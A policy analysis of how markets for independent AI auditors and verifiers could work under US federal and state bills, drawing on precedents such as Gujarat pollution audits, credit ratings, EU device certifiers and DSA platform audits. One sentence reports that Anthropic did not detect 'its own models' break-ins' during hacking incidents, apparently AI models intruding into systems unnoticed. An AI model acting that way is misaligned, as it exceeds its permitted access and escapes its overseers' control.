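The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor to lie if there were no repeat visits, and auditors known for leniency would still attract factories if auditors weren't assigned. A flat fee wouldn't help much if it were too low to pay for the work. The old system also shows that limits on rehiring the same auditor and a threat to revoke certificates can achieve very little when the regulator hardly checks the audits.

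### Scholl's case against a market of verifiers

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst who studied the economics of AI at the research institute RAND, expects licensed verifiers to have the same problem. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he says he thinks verifiers would apply the minimum safety rules the government allowed and compete for developers by being quick and cheap.

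His best evidence is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified these agencies, as it would certify IVOs. An agency that refused would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive and never threatened an agency's survival.

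Scholl also doubts that governments would punish a large verifier severely. Governments have avoided destroying big accounting firms because so few are left. Customers might not push for strict inspection either, since some AI buyers would prefer a lightly inspected product with more features. Those buyers would get the benefits, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a disaster.

### Freedman's case for one

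Scholl was answering an article by Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the non-profit that promotes the IVO model. Freedman wants elected governments to set safety goals and licensed experts to establish whether developers meet them. His strongest argument is that there is so little outside checking now that even an imperfect verifier with a legal duty to report could improve on it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned about the summer's AI hacking incidents only because the companies involved disclosed them. Anthropic hadn't detected its own models' break-ins when they happened.

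Freedman and his co-author Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the model, also expect a market to increase the supply of expertise. Engineers and security researchers would have a reason to build careers outside AI developers, and insurers would get independent evidence about AI risks. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* adds that verifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature could change the law.

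Freedman and Hadfield don't address auditor shopping, which is central to Scholl's case. The FRONTIER Act would prevent some of it by requiring an IVO to report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer couldn't hide a critical assessment and look for a more favourable one. But the developer could still choose a lenient IVO at the start, or move to one later.

Fathom itself seems less confident about competition when verification is compulsory. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026), it wrote that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and that "a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one". Yet the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory, and Freedman and Hadfield praise the Act partly because it would create a market.

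Fathom doesn't explain the distinction, but it makes sense if a developer volunteers for verification to impress its customers, since approval from a verifier known for leniency wouldn't impress them. Developers would have less reason to avoid lenient verifiers if the government also rewarded approval with legal protection, as Fathom has proposed, because a lenient verifier's certificate could then protect a developer as well as a strict one's.

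### Could someone else choose and pay the verifier?

The most direct response to auditor shopping is to take the choice of verifier away from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and change a developer's assessors after a set period. If each developer contributed 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million each.

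| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier? | Who pays it? | Does anyone recheck its work? | Does accuracy affect its pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | Hardly ever | No |
| Gujarat's experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Yes, 20% of readings | Yes, in the second year |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | The government can order extra assessments | No, but serious failures can cost it its licence |
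| Koivula and Tlaie's plan | The fund | Developers, through the fund | A second reviewer, in principle | The plan includes no such rule |

The plan includes two of Gujarat's main changes, outside selection and pooled payment. The fund would also need to pay for regular rechecks to test whether assessors were telling the truth. A weaker version, in which a pool paid whichever verifier the developer picked, would still let the developer shop for a lenient one.

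Anthropic supports pooled funding and, according to Fathom, also wants safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. But verifiers also depend on developers for access to their models, even when, like METR, they charge developers nothing. Developers would therefore have to give the same access to any verifier the fund sent, including one that had criticised them.

A public body could also assign verifiers itself. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better safety tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the public body could preserve competition by giving more work or higher pay to verifiers whose findings held up when rechecked. Verifiers would then compete to be accurate instead of to please developers.

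This would be harder to arrange for AI than for factory pollution. The regulator in Gujarat could pick at random from dozens of audit firms, but a random pick is pointless for a developer with only one suitable verifier. Rechecking would also work better for some jobs than for others. A second team could repeat a test of a model's hacking ability if it had the same version of the model and the same access, and it could reread the records behind a compliance audit. But it couldn't settle whether a developer's risk threshold was acceptable the way a second water sample can settle a dispute about pollution.

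Barahona and colleagues recommend choosing a single vehicle inspection firm for each area by public tender, similar to the systems in Ireland, Portugal and Spain. Their other option is to assign drivers to a station and tax those who switch. An AI regulator could hold a tender for each developer's verifier, which would keep some competition but prevent the developer from shopping for a lenient one. However, a verifier that won every tender would be very hard to replace.

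AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks could lose its own money, so it would have a reason to investigate properly. But insurers also compete for clients, and an AI catastrophe could cost more than an insurer could pay. If insurers lack independent evidence about these risks, as Freedman and Hadfield say, they would need good verifiers too.

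### Why a lower HHI isn't always good news

A fall in the HHI shows that verifiers are sharing the work more evenly, but not why. In the earlier example, four verifiers had six developers as clients and the HHI by engagements was 2,778. If two new verifiers each won a client, one from W and one from X, it would fall to 1,667, the lowest possible score for six engagements. It would fall by the same amount whether the new verifiers had better tests or were willing to overlook more problems.

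A rise in the HHI can be equally misleading. If the government revoked Z's licence for careless work and Z's client moved to W, the HHI would rise to 3,889, even if W did a much better audit.

A government therefore needs to measure quality as well as the HHI, and counting the problems that verifiers report isn't enough. In Gujarat, the factories' pollution fell under the new audit system. But auditors in that system reported pollution readings 50 to 70 per cent higher than auditors in the old one did, so anyone who read only the audit reports would have thought the reform had made pollution worse.

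Comparing verifiers with one another could also miss the problem, since a lenient one won't stand out if its rivals are just as lenient. The government would need to have independent experts repeat a sample of each verifier's work. It should also investigate cases where a developer changes verifier after a critical report. There are so few developers that it could check in every such case whether the new verifier found the same problems and, if not, whether the developer had fixed them.

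## What keeps new verifiers out of the market?

A new verifier needs experience with unreleased models to win work, but developers usually don't give a verifier access to those models until it has won work. It also has to hire scarce staff, pay for computing, buy insurance and comply with a growing list of state and federal rules. Some of these barriers keep out people who would do the job badly, while others mostly protect existing verifiers from competition.

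### Access and security

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to see the records, staff and systems they need, and Illinois gives its auditors a similar right to materials. But the right starts only once a developer has hired the verifier. An organisation without a client has to practise on public models, and it can't learn from them how a company decides whether to release a model or how its internal safeguards work.

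Even established testers sometimes get only a few days with a new model. The most useful figures would be how many first-time verifiers asked each developer for access in a year, how many it accepted, and how many working days of access it gave them. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its assessment report. A reviewer could count those limits, but the reports would cover only verifiers that had already gained access.

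Developers have good reasons to be careful, since a thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) would have the model. In Illinois, a developer can make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises developers to write whatever protections they need into the auditor's contract. A small verifier that works on site doesn't have to build its own secure room, but its staff have to travel and may not be able to use their usual tools.

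The FRONTIER Act would allow the same restrictions on compliance auditors. Restrictions on IVOs would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. But an IVO would have to keep its unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years, so it would need secure storage for secrets that foreign governments might try to steal. Under California's SB 813, the state will consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to end an IVO's designation. A reviewer could ask verifiers how much they spend on security per engagement, and how many engagements they lost or delayed because a developer rejected their security arrangements. The theft of a METR access key this year suggests that such rejections would sometimes be justified.

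### Staff and computing

Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to shrink the pool of qualified auditors significantly in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The firm suggests that developers also consider cybersecurity auditors, who might be able to learn what else they need before the audit requirement begins in 2028.

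Developers want to hire the same people as verifiers, and can offer them shares as well as a salary. A verifier with 30 technical staff might have only three who can lead an audit. If one of them leaves, the verifier can run a third fewer audits at once, even though it has lost only 3 per cent of its technical staff. A review should therefore count the lead auditors who leave each year, how many of them join a developer, and how long it takes to replace them. Illinois requires compliance audit reports to list the people involved, and the FRONTIER Act would too, so a reviewer with access to the unredacted reports could follow individuals from one year to the next.

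Computing costs are a barrier mainly for organisations that test models, because compliance auditors spend most of their time on records and interviews. Testing an AI agent can mean running it on hundreds of tasks, several times each. A test with 200 tasks, each run five times at $40 a run, would cost $40,000, and running it on three versions of a model would cost $120,000. Developers give METR free access to their models, but a newcomer may have to pay. The FRONTIER Act's access rules cover a developer's "systems" but don't specify who pays for the computing. To measure this barrier, a government could collect the computing cost of each engagement, including the part the developer covered.

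### Insurance and reputation

If a verifier approved a model that went on to cause a disaster, the victims might sue the verifier too. The losses could exceed $1 billion, which a small organisation couldn't pay and an insurer might refuse to cover.

The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this risk for IVOs. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the law and the government's guidance could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

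Section 4(c) gives compliance auditors no such immunity, and SB 813 gives none to California's IVOs. A small organisation might therefore be able to work as a federal IVO but not afford the insurance for a compliance audit, even though the audit is the simpler job. However, a verifier that can't be sued has one less reason to be careful. A government could detect an insurance barrier from the premium as a share of the verifier's fees and the number of insurers that refused cover or excluded catastrophes.

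New verifiers also lack a reputation, which is hard to buy. A developer's board would find it difficult to justify choosing an unknown auditor, even a competent one. In company auditing, almost all of Arthur Andersen's largest clients moved to another of the largest firms. The Illinois law is fairly open to newcomers because its competence test does not require a firm to have audited a frontier developer before, but developers may still be unwilling to hire a firm without that experience. A reviewer could measure how willing they are by tracking the share of new engagements that go to verifiers with no previous frontier client, and the number of newcomers that developers invite to bid.

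### Licences and state registers

To become an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would keep its methods up to date and how it would get developers to fix problems. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only if every element of the plan was adequate. The bill sets no deadline for deciding an application, so a small organisation could have to pay specialists for a year while it waits for a decision.

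amuse on X (2026), an opinion newsletter that worries about a bottleneck of assessors, wants the government to give rejected applicants written reasons and publish waiting times for assessments. Both are sensible ideas, whatever one thinks of the newsletter's politics. To detect a licensing barrier, a review would also need the median time from a complete application to a decision, the share of applications rejected and the cost of applying.

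Subcontracting might let a specialist avoid the queue. The specialist could work for a licensed IVO and gain experience inside a developer, apparently without a licence of its own.

A high flat registration fee would burden a small laboratory far more than a global accounting firm. California will charge auditors on its register an annual fee of no more than the reasonable cost of running the register. In August 2025 the responsible agency estimated that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to a Senate committee's analysis of AB 1405. If fees covered all of it, each auditor would pay $25,000 to $50,000 if 200 registered, or $250,000 to $500,000 if only 20 did. The real fee may be much lower, because the estimate was for an earlier version of the bill and the state could pay part of the cost itself.

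Other states could add their own requirements. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, complained that Ohio's proposal for IVOs and Connecticut's pilot differ from California's approach, according to an Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. TechNet opposed SB 813 and had an interest in making it look burdensome, but differing state requirements are a real problem. If New York's bill passes, an auditor that wants to work in all three big states in 2029 will need to register in California, obtain accreditation in New York and meet the competence test in Illinois.

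Some provisions would reduce the duplication. SB 813 would require California to accept equivalent audits and reports where practicable, and Illinois can let developers comply instead with a federal law that sets substantially equivalent standards. A review should record how many auditors work in only one state and how much the others spend on each extra registration.

### How independence rules narrow the field

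Many of the people who best understand frontier models learned about them by working for a developer, and some still hold its shares. The independence rules could therefore exclude the experts that a verifier most needs. The rules are much stricter for federal IVOs than for other verifiers:

| | FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act, IVO | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
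| **Independent of whom?** | The developer it audits | The whole AI industry | The developer it audits | The party it assesses |
| **Financial ties** | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Regulations would set the limits | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Must not affect the IVO's judgement |
| **Payment** | Allowed, but not conditional on the result | Regulations would set any limits | Allowed, but not conditional on the result | Allowed at market rates, but not conditional on the result |
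| **Staff with conflicts** | The report must disclose them | The IVO would have to audit its own staff and leaders | The report must disclose them | The IVO must identify and manage them |

Illinois bans financial interests between a developer and the auditor it hires. An employee's old shares might not trigger the ban, but the auditor would have to disclose them if they created a conflict of interest.

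Federal regulators would have to decide what independence from the whole AI industry means. A literal interpretation could exclude anyone whose pension fund owns shares in Alphabet or Meta, a large part of the American workforce. A sensible rule would ignore small holdings in diversified funds and focus on people who own shares directly. Former employees of AI companies may find their shares hard to sell if the company isn't listed.

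A conflict-of-interest rule that covers the whole industry can exclude many more experts than one that covers only the client. Suppose a verifier has 30 experts. Eight have ties to developer 1, six to developer 2 and four to developer 3, and no expert has ties to more than one. If the rule covers only the client, the verifier can assign 22 experts to developer 1, 24 to developer 2 and 26 to developer 3. If it covers the whole industry, the verifier has only 12 experts for any of them. A reviewer could ask every verifier how many qualified staff it has left for each developer after excluding those with conflicts.

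When California writes its criteria, SB 813 requires it to consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses. Many AI researchers, including METR's, now use developers' models in their work. California will have to decide whether a verifier that would struggle to work without a developer's product is independent of that developer.

California has already relaxed one independence rule. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of completing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit. The limit on former employees now covers only people who had a material role in the matter under audit, so someone from a developer's marketing department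 could audit its safety controls immediately after leaving. These changes give verifiers more people to choose from, but they also let auditors work on an audit while hoping the client will hire them once it is finished.

### California's exemption for accountants

AB 1405 makes compliance easier for licensed accountants. Like other auditors, they must register, pay the fee and keep records for ten years, but they count as having met the law's requirements on independence and the contents of audit reports. To qualify, they must follow California's accountancy law, the ethics code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the AICPA's attestation standards, which govern checks on claims other than ordinary company accounts. Their reports must also cover the subjects the law requires.

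The exemption covers everyone in a licensed accounting firm who works within the scope of its permit. An AI researcher who moved from a specialist laboratory to such a firm could do the same audit under different rules.

The main argument for favoring accountants is that they already have a regulator. In 2025 the California Board of Accountancy warned that the bill could create overlapping responsibilities and extra costs. Under the final law, if the state agency finds that an accountant has broken the rules, the Board investigates and reports back. CalCPA's *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026), a paper from the state's professional body for accountants, says that California should build on this existing system and avoid admitting providers without comparable standards and oversight. The paper is lobbying by a profession that would gain the work. CalCPA got only part of what it wanted,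 since the law also lets non-accountants register.

The existing standards have value. Accountants have long experience of documenting evidence and managing conflicts, whereas a new AI laboratory may have to write its procedures from scratch. But following an accounting code doesn't prove that a firm can tell whether a model is dangerous. The code requires professional competence in general terms, while the rules for other auditors specifically require the team to have any specialised expertise the audit needs.

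The exemption could also become more valuable over time. The law lets the agency adopt extra standards on independence and competence, but accountants would automatically satisfy those too. If the agency tightened its rules in 2030, a specialist laboratory would have to comply, while an accounting firm could continue under the AICPA's rules.

This gives the whole accounting profession an advantage, from small local firms to the Big Four, but the largest firms are better placed to use it because they can afford to hire AI experts and bring them under their existing permits. A specialist laboratory can't get the same treatment just by employing an accountant, because the laboratory itself would need a permit.

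The wording of Illinois's law may give accountants a smaller advantage. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the law requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", which is also the name of accountants' own rules. The FRONTIER Act refers more loosely to generally accepted "approaches".

California could test whether its exemption is justified by having experts recheck a sample of audits from exempt and non-exempt firms, without telling the experts which firms were exempt. If the exempt firms missed no more problems than the others, the lighter rules would be doing no obvious harm. If they missed more but still won most of the work, the exemption would be protecting accountants from competition while the public got worse audits.

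### What happened to Europe's medical-device certifiers

The European Union tightened its rules for medical device certifiers faster than they could adapt. These certifiers, called notified bodies, must approve most of the riskier devices before companies can sell them in the EU. Manufacturers choose and pay their certifier, but a national authority must designate it first.

In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, one of Europe's largest certification companies, had approved the manufacturer's quality system. The EU began to supervise certifiers more closely in 2013. Its 2017 medical-device regulation made every certifier apply for a new designation and set stricter requirements for medical expertise and for the clinical evidence behind each device.

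| Date | Designated certifiers |
|---|---|
| Early 2010s, old rules | Roughly 80 |
| 2017, old rules | Just under 60 |
| May 2021, when the new rules took effect | 20 |
| January 2023, new rules | 36 |
| 2025, new rules | About 50 |

Part of the fall came before the 2017 regulation, when closer supervision pushed some certifiers out. Designation under the new rules was also slow. Certifiers could apply from November 2017, but the first wasn't designated until January 2019.

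Manufacturers soon had to wait for certification. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules, and certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates. The certifiers expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, but more than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire in 2023 and 2024. The trade association MedTech Europe reported in 2022 that certification took 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as before. Its members wanted more time, which gave them a reason to emphasise delays, but the certifiers' own figures also showed a serious backlog.

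The EU had already postponed the start of the new rules by a year because of the pandemic. In March 2023 it extended the deadline for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for most others, provided that manufacturers applied in time.

The shortage of certifiers was only one cause of the backlog. Each certificate took more work under the new rules, the pandemic disrupted inspections, and many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. A government that tracked only the number of certifiers could have misjudged the recovery, because a newly designated certifier needs time to train staff before it can handle many applications.

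The European Commission therefore regularly surveys the certifiers, asking how many applications they have received and refused, how many certificates they have issued and how long certification takes. A similar survey would be useful in the AI market because a licensed IVO might have no room for new clients.

AI developers could have a harder time than device manufacturers if verifiers ran short. The EU let manufacturers keep selling existing devices while they waited. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act contains no extension for a developer that can't find an IVO with capacity, and the penalty for not having one could reach $1 million a day. The government might not enforce the requirement, but that would weaken the law just as it was meant to take effect. Europe's experience supports the argument from amuse on X that Congress should build up capacity before the duty begins, because a GAO report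 on a concentrated market would come too late.

### Telling useful barriers from protection for incumbents

A barrier protects quality if the verifiers it keeps out would do worse work than those it lets in. By that test, a security standard and a requirement to employ people who understand frontier models are probably worth having. Requiring auditors to register the same qualifications in several states, or to wait a year for a decision on a complete application, is much harder to defend because neither makes them better at auditing.

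Experience requirements are harder to judge because an established verifier may have learned a great deal from earlier work or may simply have entered the market first. To find out, a regulator could give applicants an invented developer's records, which contain 20 breaches of its safety framework, and count how many each applicant finds. If newcomers did as well as experienced verifiers across several exercises, a rule requiring five years of experience would mainly protect incumbents. One exercise wouldn't be enough, since finding 16 breaches instead of 15 could easily be luck.

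The reasons for rejected applications would also help show what keeps new verifiers out. The licensing system would be working as intended if most rejected applicants had weak tests or poor security, but the government would be making the access problem worse if most had adequate methods and lacked only previous frontier clients. Fees are less informative, since established verifiers might raise them because newcomers can't get in or because the work has become harder.

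Regulators can also lower some barriers without lowering the standard. Anthropic has proposed funding for new organisations that want to become evaluators, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The government could pay for promising newcomers to use computing facilities and work alongside an established verifier for a year, then give them the same test as everyone else. If they passed, that would mean a lack of money and access had been keeping capable verifiers out. If they failed, the shortage would be of skill, which easier licensing wouldn't fix.

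## How concentrated could the market for AI verification become?

The market will probably be very concentrated. About five companies are likely to be required to have an audit or assessment, and their fees may pay for only a few verifiers. Europe's yearly audits of large online platforms are already concentrated, with three accounting firms doing 17 of the first 19.

### How many developers will need a verifier?

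Nobody has published a list of covered developers. Illinois will probably have one first, because large frontier developers must file disclosure statements with a state agency from 1 January 2027, a year before their audits begin, according to Levi and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would also make the Under Secretary publish the names of the large developers that had filed. Until then, anyone estimating demand has to guess from what is known about each company's size and models:

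| Developer | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large | FRONTIER Act, very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| xAI | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Perhaps two young laboratories with large funding and few sales | No | Possible | No |
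| **Number of developers** | **5 to 10** | **5 to 12** | **5 to 10** |

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are easily big enough, but it is unclear whether each has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, because companies rarely disclose this figure. The federal bill also counts the computing used to fine-tune an existing model, so a company that heavily retrained someone else's model might pass the threshold. It is also unclear how much of each company's spending counts as AI development, since a data centre rented out to customers may not qualify.

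The bill applies to developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include the Chinese companies, but an American regulator might struggle to make them open their records to a verifier.

The young laboratories appear only in the federal bill's lower tier, which has a much lower revenue threshold than Illinois.

The federal list could change every month, because the bill would test each company's last 36 months on the first day of each month. A developer that newly qualified would have 90 days to hire a verifier. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them, so these changes could only reduce the number of developers that must hire a verifier.

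Illinois alone would therefore create 5 to 10 engagements in 2028. If the FRONTIER Act passed and the Illinois law stayed in force, the five developers most likely to be covered would each need an Illinois audit, a federal compliance audit and an adequacy assessment, for a total of 15 engagements a year. If one audit satisfied both governments, the total would be 10. At the top of the range, there would be 32 engagements with separate audits and 22 with a shared one.

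Illinois might require five audits in the first year, and New York's bill could add another five to ten. Voluntary work is harder to predict but may be just as important. OpenAI signed four contracts with evaluators on one day in November.

### How many verifiers can the work pay for?

A verifier has to pay for secure offices, test software, insurance and senior staff whether it has one client or five. These fixed costs limit how many verifiers can survive.

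In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991), Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss used small, isolated American towns to study how competition changes as more firms enter a market. They compared the size of town that could support one dentist or plumber with the size that could support two, three or more. If a second firm needed a town more than twice as big, competition had probably reduced what each firm earned per customer. They found that most of this effect came with the second or third firm and later entrants changed little.

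The same reasoning works for verifiers. Suppose developers spend $30 million a year on verification, and each verifier has fixed costs of $4 million. The margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the work on each engagement, and it falls as verifiers compete on price. With N verifiers of equal size, each one earns:

(total revenue × margin) ÷ N

If that is less than $4 million, at least one verifier will eventually leave. Turning the formula around gives the revenue that the whole market needs to support N verifiers, which is N × $4 million ÷ margin:

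| Verifiers | Margin | Each earns, before fixed costs | Revenue the market would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | $5.25 million | $22.9 million |
| 3 | 30% | $3 million | $40 million |
| 4 | 28% | $2.1 million | $57.1 million |

The market can support two verifiers, each with $1.25 million left over, but three would each lose $1 million a year. Supporting three would require a market 75 per cent bigger than the smallest one that supports two.

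These figures are invented, but they show how much the size of the market depends on which developers qualify. If five developers each bought two $3 million engagements, they would spend $30 million. If Amazon and Microsoft, whose status is uncertain, also qualified, the seven developers would spend $42 million, just enough to support three verifiers.

The calculation assumes that every verifier can do both compliance audits and adequacy assessments. If a separate group of firms did each job, each group would share only $15 million. Two firms in the same group would earn $2.6 million each, too little to cover their costs, so each job would end up with a monopoly. A government that wanted more verifiers for each job would therefore have a reason to let one organisation do both, even if it banned doing both for the same client.

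Donors can change the result, since a non-profit doesn't have to cover its costs from fees. But a grant to a newcomer might push out an existing verifier. If three verifiers each lost $1 million a year, donors would have to give $3 million a year to keep all of them open.

A large accounting firm has another advantage, because it already has offices, lawyers and systems for checking its own work. If its extra fixed costs were only $2 million a year, it would make a $1 million profit in a market with three verifiers while its two specialist rivals lost money. One of the specialists would probably leave first, even if it did better work.

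### Will the market have room for more verifiers as it grows?

A growing market may stay concentrated if fixed costs grow too. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why some large markets still have only a few firms. In some industries, companies compete by spending more on advertising or research, and these costs don't depend on how many customers a company has. When the market grows, the leaders spend more to attract the extra customers, and smaller firms can't match that spending.

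Suppose spending on AI verification doubles to $60 million. If each verifier's fixed costs stay at $4 million, the market can support four verifiers. If fixed costs also double, to $8 million, the market can still support only two, because three would each earn $6 million before fixed costs, too little to cover them.

Sutton's argument applies most directly when customers want better quality, and a developer that only needs a report to satisfy the law may not pay extra for a better one. But the FRONTIER Act could raise fixed costs anyway. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, so every IVO would have to keep developing its tests even if no client asked for better ones.

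European auditors already have to cover more each year. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the 2025–2026 audits expanded to cover a code on disinformation and detailed rules on giving researchers data, and that new guidelines on protecting children were likely to affect them too. Some of the extra work adds to the cost of each audit, but an auditor has to learn the new rules only once, however many clients it has.

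### Who audits large online platforms in Europe?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to get an independent audit every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor. These audits are the closest precedent for the American laws because the customers include Google and Meta and the auditors have to judge how companies handle broad risks to society. The law firm Cooley also compares the Illinois audits with DSA audits.

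The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. EY's ten included five social media platforms, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), and four Google services besides YouTube, which appear in the references of *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). Counting every report gives these shares:

| Auditor | Services audited | Share | Companies audited | Share |
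|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 53% | 5 | 38% |
| Deloitte | 4 | 21% | 3 | 23% |
| KPMG | 3 | 16% | 3 | 23% |
| FTI Consulting | 1 | 5% | 1 | 8% |
| Holistic AI | 1 | 5% | 1 | 8% |
| **HHI** | **3,518** | | **2,663** | |

The HHI is much lower when calculated by company rather than by service, because Google accounts for five of EY's ten services. EY, Deloitte and KPMG together audited 89 per cent of the services and 85 per cent of the companies. PwC, the other Big Four firm, did none of the audits.

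The second round, in 2025, covered 23 services. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that only AliExpress and X had changed auditor among the original 19. Google, for example, reappointed EY for all five of its services. EY, Deloitte and KPMG therefore did at least 16 of the 23 audits, or 70 per cent. Their total could be as high as 20 if AliExpress and three of the four new services also hired them. FTI audited the fourth, Pornhub.

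If none of the new services chose EY, its share would have fallen from 53 to 43 per cent while it kept every client. A reader who saw only the percentages might think that rivals had started taking its clients.

Companies had not published all of the third round's reports by 1 December 2026, so nobody can calculate market shares for that round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited the shopping site Shein, and FTI audited AliExpress and Pornhub.

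The European Commission considered concentration in advance. Its audit rules, which Lexaris reproduces, let a platform divide an audit among several organisations or hire a consortium, partly to avoid unintended effects on the market for auditors. But each of the first 19 services had a single lead auditor, so the option did little to spread the work in the first round of audits.

### Why the same few firms left the same gaps

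The accounting firms EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry group called the European Contact Group. It advised auditors that they should often give no opinion on an obligation if the Commission was already investigating the platform over it. The Commission might have evidence that the auditor hadn't seen, and an auditor whose opinion clashed with the Commission's could face legal trouble.

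In the first round, auditors declined to judge how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had handled systemic risks. In the third, Deloitte left out seven of Shein's risks for the same reason. Advice from one trade group could therefore leave several of the most important platforms without an outside opinion at the same time, where regulators were most worried.

FTI did not follow this advice when it audited X in 2024, and it was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on systemic risk. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. Albert thinks X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to be more cautious. X might have had other reasons, and some European audit rules require companies to change auditors regularly, but a switch after negative opinions looks suspicious.

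FTI has still found clients. By the third round it was auditing AliExpress, which had left KPMG. FTI reported that AliExpress hadn't shown that its protections against illegal and unsafe products worked well enough. It also rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. So a strict auditor from outside the Big Four can survive in this market, though three years is too short to tell whether FTI will keep those clients.

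The audits may also be getting easier to pass. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11 to 6 per cent between the first two rounds. KPMG treats this as a steady improvement by the platforms. It could also mean that auditors became more lenient, and KPMG isn't neutral because it is one of them.

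### Who might end up doing the work?

Accounting firms could take most of the compliance audits, and the European audits suggest that vague standards won't prevent this. Auditors had no agreed test of whether a platform had handled its systemic risks well enough, so most checked whether it had a documented process for assessing those risks. Accountants already know how to check documented processes, and they could check an AI developer's safety framework in the same way.

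They also know many of the likely customers. In the first European round, EY audited Google and Meta services, KPMG audited Amazon's store, and Deloitte audited Microsoft's Bing and LinkedIn. OpenAI will soon need a DSA auditor. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and the extra duties apply from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A firm that wins that work could have experience inside OpenAI before the Illinois audits begin.

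The FRONTIER Act would make entry easier still, because a compliance auditor could meet the competence test partly through experience of "contracting with" experts in frontier model safety, without having to employ them. Levi and colleagues also suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois deadline. Firms that carry out these trials could have an advantage in winning the first contracts for compulsory audits.

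*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a possible future in which the Big Four also buy the start-ups that test AI models. That would leave fewer independent specialists as well as fewer compliance auditors.

Specialists are more likely to keep the adequacy assessments and the technical tests. An IVO would have to keep its methods up to date and be independent of the whole AI industry, which could exclude accounting and consulting firms that help sell AI software. An IVO's immunity from most lawsuits would also help small organisations.

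Customers could still have very little choice, since each speciality might have only one or two capable testers. The specialists would also depend on grants or high fees if there were as few customers as the demand estimate suggests.

Holistic AI was the only specialist AI company to do a DSA audit in the first round. It audited Wikipedia, and did so again in the second round. KPMG found that Wikipedia went from having no negative opinions in the first round to having the highest share of them of any service in the second. Specialists can evidently be strict with a client, but Wikipedia is run by a non-profit and isn't much like an AI developer with billions of dollars at stake.

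The third possibility is that a public body does the most sensitive assessments. Josh Gottheimer favours giving them to the National Security Agency. Congress would be more likely to agree with him after a serious incident, a failure to license any IVOs, or evidence that private verifiers couldn't get the security clearances they needed.

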